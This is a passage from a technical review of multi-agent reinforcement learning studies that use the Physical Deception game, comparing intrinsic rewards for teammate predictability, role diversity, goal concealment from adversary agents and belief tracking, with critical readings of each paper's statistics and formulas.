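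Covering the landmarks requires teammates to do different things, which might seem hard for agents that share one policy. *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020) studies this in FortAttack, a game in which five attackers try to reach a fort that five guards defend. Every agent can shoot opponents with a laser. The attackers win if any of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill all the attackers or hold them off until time runs out. The agents on each team have the same abilities and network parameters.

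The two teams' strategies developed in response to each other:

- The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort.
- The attackers then came from all directions, so that one could slip in from the side.
- The guards spread out and stopped them.
- Most of the attackers then advanced on the right and drew the guards' fire, while one waited on the left and slipped in once the guards were busy.
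- The guards learned to cover a wider area, and the trick stopped working.

The attackers received no reward specifically for dividing up the work. Agents with the same policy can still act differently because each sees the game from its own position, and any of them can take over a role if it is in the right place. As in Physical Deception, only one attacker had to reach the target, so the others could act as decoys.

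Deka and Sycara saw the diversion working in a guard's network, which weights each opponent by how much it influences the guard's next action. One guard gave most of its weight to an aggressive attacker on the right and shifted it to the attacker on the left only when the left one had almost reached the fort. Everyone in this game could see everyone's position and knew where the fort was, so the hidden information was which attacker posed the real threat.

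The diversion worked only until the guards adapted. When Deka and Sycara trained a single guard policy against strategies drawn at random from all the attackers' earlier ones, the guards' reward rose steadily instead of oscillating.

### When modelling the opponent did not help

*Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proposes PR2, a method that seems well suited to Physical Deception. A PR2 agent learns to predict how the other agents would respond to each action it might take, and uses those predictions to choose its action. This is a simple form of theory of mind. Each agent trains with its own critic and has no access to the others' policies.

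Wen and colleagues tested an actor-critic version of PR2 on several competitive particle-world tasks, scoring each match by the agents' reward minus the adversary's. PR2 beat DDPG, DDPG with an added opponent model, and another multi-agent method, but it lost to MADDPG and did particularly badly on Physical Deception.

They believe this happened because MADDPG's centralized critic had access to the PR2 agents' exact policies during training, while the PR2 agents had no such access to MADDPG's. The adversary would then have discovered the deceptive strategy before the test began. The match scores alone can't confirm this conjecture. MADDPG adversaries also did better than DDPG adversaries against almost every team in the 2017 results, so the PR2 agents may have faced a stronger opponent. If the conjecture is right, the PR2 team's strategy depended on the adversary not knowing it, whereas covering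 both landmarks by a rule unrelated to the target doesn't depend on keeping the rule secret.

### How researchers use the task in 2026

The 2017 success rates are old results from small networks, and separate training no longer looks like the handicap it was then. Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, compared six methods in which every agent learns alone. On Physical Deception, now usually called Simple Adversary, the methods' normalised scores ranged from 95.6 to 105.5. On a task where agents must cover landmarks without colliding, they ranged from 24.3 to 86.1. Martinez and colleagues' own method, which gives each agent pretrained models that predict the consequences of its actions, scored 105.8 on Simple Adversary, only 0.3 above the best of the six. These scores measure reward and can't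 be compared with the 2017 success rates, but they suggest that the early failure was due more to DDPG than to separate training.

In other comparisons, too, the task no longer distinguishes good methods from better ones. In *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) tested a critic that receives information only about nearby agents, an idea Lowe and colleagues had left for future work. They increased the number of agents and landmarks from three to nine while each critic covered only its own agent and the two nearest others, and found no significant difference from MADDPG. They used the version of the task in PettingZoo, a maintained library of multi-agent environments, because nobody maintains the original code any more.

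Jensen and Goppelsroeder also warn that a higher total reward in an adversarial task doesn't necessarily mean better agents. Mao and colleagues found an example when they studied a learner that has to infer its opponent's reward by playing against it. Their standard was a set of agents trained on the true rewards, with which the team earned 5.03 and the adversary −18.91. With a comparison method that had learned the rewards badly, the team earned 13.09, partly because the method also produced a worse adversary, which earned −22.19. Mao and colleagues' own method came close to the standard, with 4.84 for the team and −19.53 for the adversary. Since they treated the two teammates as a single learner, their experiment didn't test coordination between separate agents.

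Others use the task mainly as a difficult test for their methods. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, gave three agents a team reward only at the end of each episode, to test whether an intrinsic reward (an extra one added by the designer) would help them explore. Agents with this extra reward achieved a higher team reward than agents rewarded for varying their own observations, but Aydeniz and colleagues did not report how often the adversary found the target. *QSIM* (2026) uses the task as a mixed cooperative-competitive test of a method for correcting overestimated action values. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, instead try to make the agents' behaviour understandable by approximating trained policies with logical rules. They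 also measure how much the rules differ between agents, which shows more directly than comparing rewards whether teammates have taken on separate roles.

Researchers have also used Physical Deception to test intrinsic rewards. Some of these reward agents for being predictable to their teammates, and others for controlling what the adversary believes.

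## Rewarding teammates for being predictable to each other

Agents that learn separately often fail to divide the work. In cooperative navigation, a particle-world task in which several agents try to cover several goals, two agents may head for the same goal because neither can tell where the other is going. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for "expectation alignment", addresses this with an intrinsic reward for behaving as teammates expect. The idea comes from zoology, where locusts and other animals move as a group by anticipating the neighbours they can see. If an agent predictably takes the goal closest to it, its teammates can look for another.

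An adversary may also find a predictable team easier to follow. Ma and colleagues therefore tried the opposite reward too, which encourages agents to surprise any adversary they can see.

### From a prediction error to a reward

Training repeats three steps:

1. Each agent i improves a model fᵢ, a small neural network that predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation oᵢ and its action aᵢ.
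2. The agent earns an intrinsic reward that depends on how close its actual next observation, o′ᵢ, came to what its neighbours would have predicted.
3. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the task reward plus the intrinsic reward.

In the ideal version, the intrinsic reward is

r(team) = −(1/n) Σⱼ ‖o′ᵢ − fⱼ(oᵢ, aᵢ)‖

where the sum runs over the n teammates within agent i's view, including itself, and ‖·‖ is the distance between the actual and predicted observations. Agents that train separately have no access to each other's models, so each one substitutes its own. It also limits the comparison to what both it and its neighbour can see, written i∩j:

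r(team) = −(1/n) Σⱼ ‖o′ᵢ∩ⱼ − fᵢ(oᵢ∩ⱼ, aᵢ)‖

The reward for surprising the m adversaries in view has the opposite sign:

r(adversary) = (1/m) Σₖ ‖o′ᵢ∩ₖ − fᵢ(oᵢ∩ₖ, aᵢ)‖

If the predictions are off by 0.2 and 0.4 in two teammates' views, the agent gets an intrinsic reward of −0.3. The same errors in two adversaries' views would give it +0.3. The training program divides this reward by the number of entries in the agent's observation before adding it to the task reward.

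Ma and colleagues also tested a version in which agents only have to be predictable to themselves. They compared all three versions with curiosity rewards, which do the opposite of alignment by rewarding an agent for large prediction errors so that it will explore.

### Predictable results are not hidden goals

Ma and colleagues illustrate the reward with an agent whose neighbour expects it to move up toward a goal. They say the agent earns more by moving up than down. But the model receives the agent's action as an input, so if the agent moves down, the model predicts that it will end up lower. Both moves can earn the same reward if their results are equally easy to predict.

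The formula thus measures how predictable an action's result is, not how predictable the choice of action was. In Physical Deception, an agent that runs straight to the target and one that runs straight to the decoy can both have a prediction error near zero. The reward for surprising adversaries doesn't directly favour hiding the target either, because it compares events with the agent's own model and never uses the adversary's belief about which landmark is the target.

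Prediction errors can also arise when another agent turns, two agents collide, or someone moves out of view, because an agent's observation includes the positions and velocities of everyone it can see. An agent might therefore earn the alignment reward by avoiding unpredictable neighbours, and the surprise reward by mixing with adversaries. Ma and colleagues caution that "predictability does not imply legibility". Researchers in robot motion planning make the same distinction between a straight path and one that makes its goal obvious.

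### Rewards with separate training

Ma and colleagues trained every version from five random starting points (seeds) and tested it on 1,000 episodes of 25 steps. Agents could see only 0.5 units in a world 2 units wide. In their version of Physical Deception, the team scored when an agent occupied the target and lost points when an adversary did, so getting closer to the target without occupying it earned nothing.

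In Keep-away, the team also knows which landmark is the target and the adversaries have to infer it, but the adversaries earn their reward by pushing agents away from it. Predator-prey has no hidden target, and slower adversaries chase the team. Heterogeneous navigation is cooperative navigation with a mix of small, fast agents and big, slow ones. The table gives the mean task reward with its standard error. "3v0" means three agents and no adversaries.

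| Task | No extra reward | Predictable to self | Predictable to team | Surprising adversaries | Curiosity (own view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 3v0 | 139.07 ± 13.63 | 155.88 ± 5.11 | 141.04 ± 8.04 | – | 133.93 ± 7.66 |
| Heterogeneous navigation, 4v0 | 284.42 ± 12.83 | 292.34 ± 9.24 | 311.67 ± 10.88 | – | 286.22 ± 9.97 |
| Physical Deception, 2v1 | 93.60 ± 8.61 | 69.91 ± 4.51 | 101.72 ± 6.31 | 92.20 ± 4.23 | 68.80 ± 7.93 |
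| Predator-prey, 2v2 | −4.72 ± 2.40 | −7.58 ± 2.55 | −7.69 ± 2.69 | −2.51 ± 1.70 | −6.50 ± 2.18 |
| Keep-away, 2v2 | 4.58 ± 3.27 | 12.84 ± 4.29 | 2.96 ± 4.03 | 19.46 ± 5.05 | 11.88 ± 2.88 |

Agents rewarded for being predictable to teammates scored highest on Physical Deception, where rewarding them for surprising the adversary made almost no difference. Rewarding surprise worked better than rewarding predictability in Keep-away and in a simulated football drill. In the football drill, agents scored 0.025 ± 0.001 when rewarded for surprise, 0.022 ± 0.001 when rewarded for predictability to teammates, and 0.020 ± 0.001 with no extra reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that surprising opponents may be more useful in competitive tasks than being predictable to teammates.

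The result on Physical Deception is weak. Team alignment scored 8.1 points higher than no extra reward, but the standard error of that difference is √(6.31² + 8.61²), or about 10.7. The gap in Keep-away is 14.9 points with a standard error of about 6.0, so it is about 2.5 standard errors. That narrowly passes the usual 5% test, which requires about 2.3 with five runs on each side, but it is one of many comparisons, some of which would probably pass by luck.

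Rewarding agents for being predictable to themselves is the opposite of rewarding them for curiosity, yet both rewards led to scores of about 69 on Physical Deception and about 12 in Keep-away. This is another reason for caution, because if prediction errors directly determined how well a team hid its target, reversing the reward should have moved the scores in opposite directions.

Rewarding agents for surprising adversaries may help in Keep-away because an unpredictable agent is harder to push. The same reward also ranked first in Predator-prey, where there is no target to hide, which is consistent with this explanation, though its lead was within the noise. None of the intrinsic rewards came close to solving Keep-away, where a hand-designed reward that guided the agents at every step scored 59.14.

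The intrinsic rewards depended on the quality of the model. When Ma and colleagues added noise to its predictions, task rewards tended to fall, although the size of the model's error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in task rewards.

### When a centralized critic changes the result

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with centralized training. On Physical Deception with two agents, agents trained with any form of alignment scored lower than those given no extra reward. The next table compares this result with their other tests of the task. "Limited" means the 0.5-unit view, and "full" means agents see everything. In cross-play, the agents come from different training runs.

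| Physical Deception | No extra reward | Predictable to self | Predictable to team | Surprising adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2v1, separate, limited | 93.60 ± 8.61 | 69.91 ± 4.51 | 101.72 ± 6.31 | 92.20 ± 4.23 |
| 2v1, separate, full | 82.97 ± 12.23 | 87.50 ± 15.40 | – | – |
| 2v1, centralized, limited | 117.45 ± 10.63 | 93.27 ± 3.70 | 96.49 ± 6.46 | 102.37 ± 6.98 |
| 2v1, centralized, full | 130.90 ± 6.59 | 105.74 ± 9.72 | – | – |
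| 4v2, separate, limited | 166.89 ± 27.72 | 137.38 ± 30.00 | 186.83 ± 21.92 | 182.61 ± 17.63 |
| 4v2, centralized, limited | −38.99 ± 16.18 | 13.71 ± 29.53 | 60.07 ± 13.26 | 21.67 ± 48.17 |
| 4v2, centralized, full | 97.32 ± 17.95 | 103.46 ± 28.91 | – | – |
| 4v2, separate, cross-play | 128.64 ± 17.31 | 248.16 ± 6.62 | 190.06 ± 29.10 | 228.53 ± 25.03 |

In teams of two with a centralized critic, team alignment scored 21.0 points lower than no extra reward. The standard error was about 12.4, so the gap could be due to chance. But the self-predictable version scored 24.2 points lower in the same setting, and 25.2 points lower in new runs with a full view. The two curiosity rewards, which encourage the opposite behavior, scored 111.08 and 114.32, close to the score with no extra reward. These results make a real effect more likely but don't establish one.

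The results with separate training are evidence against another possible explanation, that teammates who act alike give away the target, as in the earlier example where a second matching move raised the adversary's confidence. Giving away the target should hurt the team however it trained, but team alignment had the highest score for both team sizes with separate training. The formula also doesn't reward agents for acting alike, since two agents moving steadily toward different landmarks can both be predictable.

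Another possible explanation is that the critic already provides the coordination that alignment is meant to add. The four-agent results fit this well, because the critic alone did badly there, scoring −38.99, and adding team alignment raised the score by 99 points, nearly five standard errors. But this only explains why alignment would not help with two agents. Explaining why it hurt requires also assuming that agents gave up some task reward to earn the intrinsic reward.

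The four-agent results show that alignment doesn't always hurt under centralized training. They can't show whether the two-agent teams lost points by revealing the target or by covering it less often, because the task reward combines the two. Ma and colleagues also counted how often agents occupied the target, but those counts don't always rank the methods in the same order as the rewards. Separating the two explanations would require a record of where each agent went and which landmark the adversary chose.

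The reward for surprising adversaries also lost its advantage in Keep-away under centralized training, scoring 8.70 ± 4.44, compared with 24.94 ± 12.58 for team alignment and 35.79 ± 14.93 for no extra reward. On the tasks without adversaries, team alignment still helped in heterogeneous navigation (210.81, compared with 178.62 without it) and made little difference in cooperative navigation (119.10, compared with 113.25). In predator-prey, all the scores were close to zero, from −0.13 for surprising adversaries to −3.04 for curiosity about the team's views.

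In cross-play, the self-predictable agents beat those with no extra reward by almost 120 points, more than six standard errors. This supports the idea that predictable agents are easier for strangers to work with. Oddly, they also scored far higher with strangers than with their training partners, 248.16 against 137.38. One possible reason for part of this gain is that mixing training runs also gave the team an adversary that had never learned to read these agents.

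### Learning when to act alike

A fixed alignment reward encourages an agent to align with its teammates by the same amount in every situation. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *DCIR* that agents should sometimes match their teammates and sometimes differ from them. At every step, their dynamic consistency intrinsic reward (DCIR) adjusts how much it encourages agents to do one or the other.

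To compare agent i with teammate j, the method gives j's policy the observation that i has just received. It then measures how far the two action distributions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σₐ πⱼ(a | oᵢ) log [πⱼ(a | oᵢ) / πᵢ(a | oᵢ)]

Suppose agent i would go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If j would use the same probabilities in i's place, C is 0. If j would instead go right with probability 0.9, C is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Agent i's intrinsic reward is the sum of α × C over its teammates, where α is a weight that can be positive or negative. With α = 0.5 for this teammate, the disagreement adds 0.88 to agent i's reward, and with α = −0.5 it subtracts 0.88.

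Each agent has a separate dynamic scale network that sets these weights from everyone's observations. During training, the agent first updates its policy using the task reward and the intrinsic reward together. A centralized critic then estimates whether the update raised the task reward, and the network shifts the weights in the direction that would have raised it more.

In one episode of cooperative navigation that Lin and colleagues examined, an agent and a teammate were approaching the same goal. The network gave that teammate a weight of 0.28, which rewarded the agent for behaving differently from it. The network gave a weight of −0.05 to another teammate that had earlier given up a contested goal, and the agent likewise gave up its goal and left to look for another.

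Lin and colleagues tested what this flexibility was worth on Physical Deception with four agents and two adversaries:

- always rewarding difference scored 197.46 ± 31.92;
- always rewarding sameness scored 206.04 ± 19.93;
- using one learned weight for all teammates scored 205.90 ± 21.81;
- learning weights that ignore the observations scored 208.85 ± 17.20;
- the full method scored 224.49 ± 15.39.

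The full method scored 18 points higher than always rewarding sameness, but the standard error of that difference is about 25. The evidence for flexible weights is stronger in cooperative navigation, where the full method scored 525.92 ± 8.99, compared with 506.45 ± 8.12 for always rewarding sameness and 491.51 ± 12.16 for always rewarding difference.

Two agents are consistent here if they would respond alike to the same observation, even if they move in opposite directions. For example, teammates that both follow the rule "go to the landmark nearest you" are fully consistent but may still split up, while agents with different policies might both run to the target. The experiment therefore does not show whether moving together reveals the target to the adversary.

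The next table shows results for the larger teams with DCIR, with no extra reward, and with the best of the three forms of alignment on each task.

| Task | No extra reward | Best form of alignment | DCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 5v0 | 459.92 ± 22.44 | 498.24 ± 9.77 (self) | 525.92 ± 8.99 |
| Heterogeneous navigation, 6v0 | 616.62 ± 25.30 | 646.70 ± 23.25 (self) | 707.52 ± 16.70 |
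| Physical Deception, 4v2 | 166.89 ± 27.72 | 186.83 ± 21.92 (team) | 224.49 ± 15.39 |
| Predator-prey, 4v4 | −28.75 ± 7.30 | −9.14 ± 5.57 (self) | −7.91 ± 1.88 |
| Keep-away, 4v4 | 0.75 ± 1.82 | 11.29 ± 9.02 (surprise) | 21.45 ± 9.75 |
| Football, 3v2 | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 0.025 ± 0.001 (surprise) | 0.031 ± 0.002 |

DCIR has the best score in every row, but the comparison is unequal. DCIR uses all the agents' observations during training, while the other methods' scores match those Ma and colleagues obtained with separate training. On heterogeneous navigation, curiosity scored 702.73, within 5 points of DCIR. When Lin and colleagues doubled Physical Deception to eight agents and four adversaries, DCIR scored 622.88 ± 82.96 and training with no extra reward scored 563.42 ± 70.52, a difference again smaller than the spread in either score.

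### Does seeing the same things make play worse?

Both groups also tested their agents on a version of Physical Deception in which agents and adversaries all start at the centre of the world, with the landmarks on a circle around it. With four agents and two adversaries, DCIR lost its lead, scoring 214.61 ± 31.05 compared with 229.50 ± 28.29 for curiosity about the whole team's views. Lin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agents and adversaries all see the same things at first, so the agents have to deceive their adversaries "without confusing teammates".

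This fits Kulkarni and colleagues' point about observers who sense the same things, but even at the centre only the agents know which landmark is the target. The scores don't support it much either. DCIR's score fell by only 10 points from its usual 224.49, with a standard error of about 35, while the curiosity reward's score rose from 84.66 to 229.50. Curious agents may have done better because every landmark was out of sight at the start and the team had to search for them.

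Under centralized training, agents with a full view did better than agents with a limited view in all four comparisons in the earlier table. The four-agent team with no extra reward scored 97.32 with a full view and −38.99 with a limited one. With separate training, one score was higher with a full view and the other was lower. The centralized results also suggest that shared observations don't generally hurt the team, but this isn't a clean test, because a full view makes landmarks easier to find and probably helps the adversaries. A cleaner test would vary how much teammates' views overlap while keeping the adversaries' views fixed.

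### Newer work on sameness and difference

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work out from the reward alone when teammates should behave differently. In their model, each agent divides its effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the scores into the team's reward.

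Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two landmarks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two landmarks' scores. If a landmark's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts there, one agent is enough to cover it. Agents that must behave identically do best by dividing their effort equally, which gives a reward of 1/2, while agents that each take a different landmark get a reward of 1. If a landmark's score is instead the smaller of the two efforts, it needs both agents. Taking different landmarks then gives a reward of 0, and behaving differently has no advantage because an equal split still gives 1/2.

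Amir and colleagues prove that having teammates behave differently can't help when a task's score rewards even effort. It tends to help when a task's score rewards concentrated effort and the team's reward favours balance across tasks. Physical Deception fits the second pattern indirectly, because the decoys are worth covering only when the adversary is present. If an adversary can push agents off the target, as in Keep-away, it may be worth sending more than one agent there.

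Amir and colleagues tested their theory in a game of tag, where two learning chasers pursued two escapees. When the chasers earned a reward only if both escapees had been caught, chasers with separate networks scored 3.47 more than chasers sharing one network. In a similar landmark task, the advantage of separate networks disappeared once agents with a shared network could sense each other, because they could then split up and take different roles. This agrees with what Deka and Sycara saw in FortAttack. But the escapees followed a fixed rule, so they couldn't learn to predict the chasers.

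The same limitation applies to *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025), which uses an intrinsic reward to encourage different strategies within a team. In its football example, four learning players attack against defenders run by the game's built-in program. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) tests whether a team works faster when its leader chooses actions that make its intentions obvious to a follower. Its foraging and hunting tasks are fully cooperative, so the leader loses nothing by being obvious.

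Aydeniz and colleagues tried to reward an agent for observations that fit what its teammates see, and their extra reward improved exploration in Physical Deception. Their method compares how likely the agent's current observation is, given its teammates' observations, with how likely its previous one would be. But the published algorithm reverses the sign of this difference before turning it into a positive reward. As written, it gives the largest reward when the current observation fits less well than the previous one, which is closer to curiosity than to alignment. The improvement is therefore doubtful evidence that teammates should see similar things.

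The clearest recent analysis of a team whose opponent adapts to it is theoretical. Falco considers three teammates who must each guess the result of a coin flip that only their opponent has seen. The opponent knows in advance how each teammate will respond when it announces heads or tails. It earns 6 points for telling the truth and loses 5 for each teammate who guesses correctly.

If all three members follow the announcement, the opponent would earn 6 − 15 = −9 points by telling the truth and 0 by lying, so it lies and nobody guesses correctly. If all three ignore the announcement, they average 1.5 correct guesses. If just one follows it, the opponent gains 6 points and loses 5 by telling the truth, so it tells the truth. The follower is then always right, the other two are each right half the time, and the team averages 2 correct guesses. The team does slightly better if each member privately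 decides at random whether to follow the announcement, with a probability of following just under 0.4. The opponent still tells the truth, and the average approaches 2.1. Falco has designed an experiment with human players to test this effect but reports no results from it.

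## Rewarding agents for hiding a goal or for tracking beliefs

Strouse and colleagues designed an intrinsic reward that measures what an adversary could learn about the goal, which neither ELIGN nor DCIR does. One agent, Alice, knows the goal, and another, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Actions that reveal the goal increase Alice's reward if Bob is a friend and reduce it if he is a foe. Alice trains alone and has no model of Bob, so the method would suit tasks where practising against a real opponent is dangerous or expensive.

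### Counting a leak in bits

The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. For each position s and goal g, the training program calculates

D(s, g) = Σₐ π(a | s, g) log₂ [π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s)]

where π(a | s, g) is the probability that Alice takes action a when the goal is g, and π₀(a | s) is the average of these probabilities over all the goals. This is the divergence that DCIR uses, but it compares Alice with her own average behaviour instead of with a teammate. The average of D over the goals and the positions Alice visits is the action information, I.

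In the earlier landmark example, an agent moves toward the target with probability 0.9. Averaged over the two targets, it goes left half the time, so

I = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

An agent that always goes to the target reveals 1 bit about its goal, and one that flips a coin reveals nothing. An agent that bluffs by going to the decoy with probability 0.9 still reveals 0.53 bits, because an observer who knows its habits can infer that the target is probably the other location. Penalising the information revealed therefore encourages agents to hide their goals rather than mislead observers about them.

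Alice maximises E[r] + βI, where E[r] is her expected task reward and I is the information her move reveals about the target. Suppose a move toward the target earns 1 and a move toward the decoy earns nothing. If β is positive, Alice does best by always moving toward the target, which scores 1 + β. If β = −1, always moving toward the target scores 1 − 1 = 0, and flipping a coin scores 0.5. She then does best by moving toward the target two-thirds of the time, which reveals about 0.08 bits and scores about 0.59.

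In longer tasks, the program adds β × D to Alice's reward at every step. She can then learn to avoid both moves that reveal the goal immediately and positions that would force her to reveal it later. The average π₀ weights each goal by its probability before the episode began, so the program keeps penalizing Alice for moves toward a goal that her route has already made obvious. The measured leak can therefore be too large, but never too small.

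Strouse and colleagues tested only a single Alice. A team would have to apply the penalty to its members' joint actions. Two agents that each go to the target with probability 0.9 together reveal 0.74 bits. They could also reveal a full bit together even when neither reveals anything alone. For example, they could use a shared coin to go to the same random side when the target is left and to opposite sides when it is right.

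### Positions instead of actions

Action information assumes that Bob sees both Alice's position and her action. He may see only her position, for example if she is a robot and her actions are the forces on her joints. For such cases, Strouse and colleagues define state information, the average of log₂ [p(s | g) / p(s)], which compares how often Alice visits a position under the actual goal with how often she visits it overall. If she spends 30% of her steps in one cell when the goal is on the left and 10% when it is on the right, each visit when the goal is on the left contributes log₂(0.3/0.2), or about 0.58 bits. State information is harder to use because the program must count Alice's visits.

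State information also doesn't measure what Bob can learn from the order of Alice's positions. Strouse and colleagues reason that if it is zero, Bob can't guess the goal from her positions, but this holds only when he sees a single position. If Alice circled a room clockwise for one goal and anticlockwise for the other, she would visit every cell equally often under both, so state information would be zero. Bob would still know the goal after seeing two positions in a row.

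In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020), the adversary sees only the actions and tries to infer part of the hidden state.

### What happened to Bob

In the first of two games, Alice and Bob moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a possible goal in each top corner. The correct corner was worth 1 and the wrong one −1. With β = 0.025, Alice moved sideways toward the goal immediately, so her first action revealed it. With β = −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning, which hid the goal for most of the trip without making the trip longer.

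Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to reach the goal while watching her, with a memory that let him combine evidence over an episode. They trained five Alices for each condition and ten Bobs for each Alice, and kept the best Bob. This is a demanding test of concealment because Bob could learn Alice's habits. He still took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to share it, and Alice beat him to it more often by a similar margin. When Alice was trained without the extra reward, the results were in between, but closer to those for sharing. The versions based on actions and positions led to similar behaviour because each move in this game always had the same result.

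In the second game, each agent needed a key to open the correct one of two doors. Alice could take a key that fitted only that door, which revealed her goal to Bob, or hide her goal by taking a longer route to get a master key that fitted both. Bob started closer to the doors, so he could win the race if he knew the goal early.

| Alice's training | Alice's choice of key | How often Bob beat or tied Alice |
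|---|---|---|
| Sharing (β = 0.25) or no extra reward | Always the specific key | About 100% |
| Hiding (β = −0.25) | Master key in about half of training runs | Much less than half the time |

The penalty could thus lead Alice to give up some reward in solo training for an advantage against an opponent she had never met. But it was unreliable even in this small game, since Alice didn't find the master-key strategy in about half the runs.

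### One sign for two observers

Alice knows in advance whether Bob is a friend or a foe, so one choice of sign is enough. A team in view of an adversary has both kinds of observer at once. Suppose each bit is worth w when a teammate learns it and costs v when the adversary does. If both watch the same actions with the same background knowledge, Alice's objective is

E[r] + wI − vI = E[r] + (w − v)I

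She hides the goal from both of them if v is larger than w, and reveals it to both if w is larger. This is a problem when one teammate has to learn the goal from another. The original Physical Deception avoids it because both teammates know the target from the start.

The two terms stop cancelling when the observers differ, provided each term measures what that observer can infer from its own observations. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this for a single adversary by measuring how uncertain the secret remains given everything the adversary has observed. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) considers two observers and attributes useful differences between them to prior communication, background knowledge and sensing ability.

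A friend who knows more than the adversary can learn from an action that gives the adversary no information. In the delivery example from Kulkarni and colleagues, the friend gained log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and the adversary gained none. The advantage was smaller in their larger tests, which used delivery, driving and block-stacking tasks with five possible goals. The friend could tell roughly which objects the agent was handling, while the adversary saw only the type of action. The planner had to leave the adversary with at least three possible goals and the friend with at most three. On average, the adversary had only about 1 to 1.4 more possible goals left than the friend.

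A friend can also watch from a different place than the foe, as in the layout where the robot of Yammanuru and colleagues informed the friend while staying out of the foe's view. A feint in the same layout informed the friend almost equally well and lowered the foe's legibility score from 0.438 to 0.294. Yammanuru and colleagues also tried a layout in which the foe could see everything the friend could, but the friend had four times the foe's weight. The friend's score fell from 0.431 to 0.390 and the foe's from 0.442 to 0.400, although the formula above suggests that, with these weights, the robot should have made its goal clearer to both. By the planner's stated objective, this was worse than a straight line (0.54 compared with 0.57). This is probably because the planner optimised a substitute objective, which rewarded the foe's belief in a decoy instead of penalising its belief in the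 true goal.

The third way is to use a convention that only the friend knows, such as the shared coin in the earlier message game. A penalty on what Ann's announcement reveals would be zero in that game, because the announcement carries zero bits to anyone who doesn't know the coin. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest agreeing on semaphore signals for the same purpose. An agent that trains alone, as Alice does, has no partner to agree on a code with.

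### A reward for predicting beliefs

Action information describes Alice's behaviour but doesn't track what any particular observer believes. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) reward agents for tracking those beliefs. Each agent's network contains a layer that represents the agent's own beliefs as readable numbers, such as the probability that the left landmark is the target. Training fits these first-order beliefs to the truth. Other numbers encode whatever else the agent needs to choose an action, and a penalty on mutual information limits how much they duplicate the beliefs.

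The network also predicts the beliefs of every other agent. These predictions are second-order beliefs, and the agent's intrinsic reward is

r(belief) = −(1/K) Σᵢ error(Bᵢ, bᵢ)

where K is the number of agents, bᵢ is what agent i believes and Bᵢ is the prediction of it. Training adds this, times a weight λ, to the task reward. It has two intended effects: agents should get better at predicting others' beliefs, and they should seek situations in which those beliefs are predictable. The training program reads the true beliefs from the other agents' networks, but during play nobody needs access to them.

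The reward averages over teammates and adversaries alike, so it doesn't encourage an agent to inform teammates and mislead adversaries. For a belief about which landmark is the target, it can even discourage concealment. The error is a cross-entropy, which stays above zero when the other agent is unsure, even if the agent predicts that belief exactly. With exact predictions, the agent's reward is −ln 2, or about −0.69, if the adversary gives each of two landmarks a probability of 0.5, but about −0.06 if the adversary is 99% sure of one landmark. Any benefit to concealment must therefore come through the task reward, for example because an agent that can tell what the adversary believes is better at exploiting it.

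Oguntola and colleagues tested the idea on a variant of Physical Deception with two landmarks. No agent is told directly which landmark is the target. The team's agents observe a weighted sum of their distances to the target, while the adversary has to watch them. The episode ends when the adversary reaches either landmark or time runs out. The table gives mean rewards per episode over five seeds, with what the paper calls the variance in brackets.

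| Who predicts beliefs | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.889 (0.23) | −15.32 (0.51) |
| Both sides, their own beliefs only | 2.209 (0.11) | −15.17 (0.29) |
| Both sides, plus the team predicts others' | 2.760 (0.44) | −17.78 (0.32) |
| Both sides, plus the adversary predicts others' | 1.636 (0.41) | −14.01 (0.30) |

The team's reward rose from 1.889 to 2.760. First-order beliefs accounted for about a third of that gain, and the second-order reward added the other 0.55. If the bracketed figures are variances across the five runs, the 0.55 gain is only about 1.7 standard errors, while the adversary's loss of 2.6 points is more than seven. Giving the second-order reward to the adversary instead improved its result by 1.2 points, so the method can also help an observer uncover a team's secret. No run gave the second-order reward to both sides, which would have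 shown who benefits more.

It is less clear that the scores reflect concealment. The adversary loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, and it stops losing reward when it reaches either landmark. An adversary that commits to a landmark quickly can therefore score higher without guessing the target more accurately, and Oguntola and colleagues observed that their adversary moved more decisively with the second-order reward. The team's agents drifted to separate landmarks even without belief predictions. With the second-order reward, they also sometimes swapped landmarks, which may have confused the adversary. A count of how often the adversary chose the target would help settle the question.

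The printed formula for the adversary's reward also contradicts the text. According to the text, the adversary receives a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for reaching the decoy, both larger the earlier it arrives. The formula reverses these signs, so an adversary that arrived a quarter of the way through an episode would gain 0.75 at the decoy and lose 0.75 at the target. This is probably a misprint, since the adversary's stated aim is to find the target quickly. If the program used the printed signs, the adversary had a reason to go to the decoy, though the bonus is never more than 1 and the totals are around −15.

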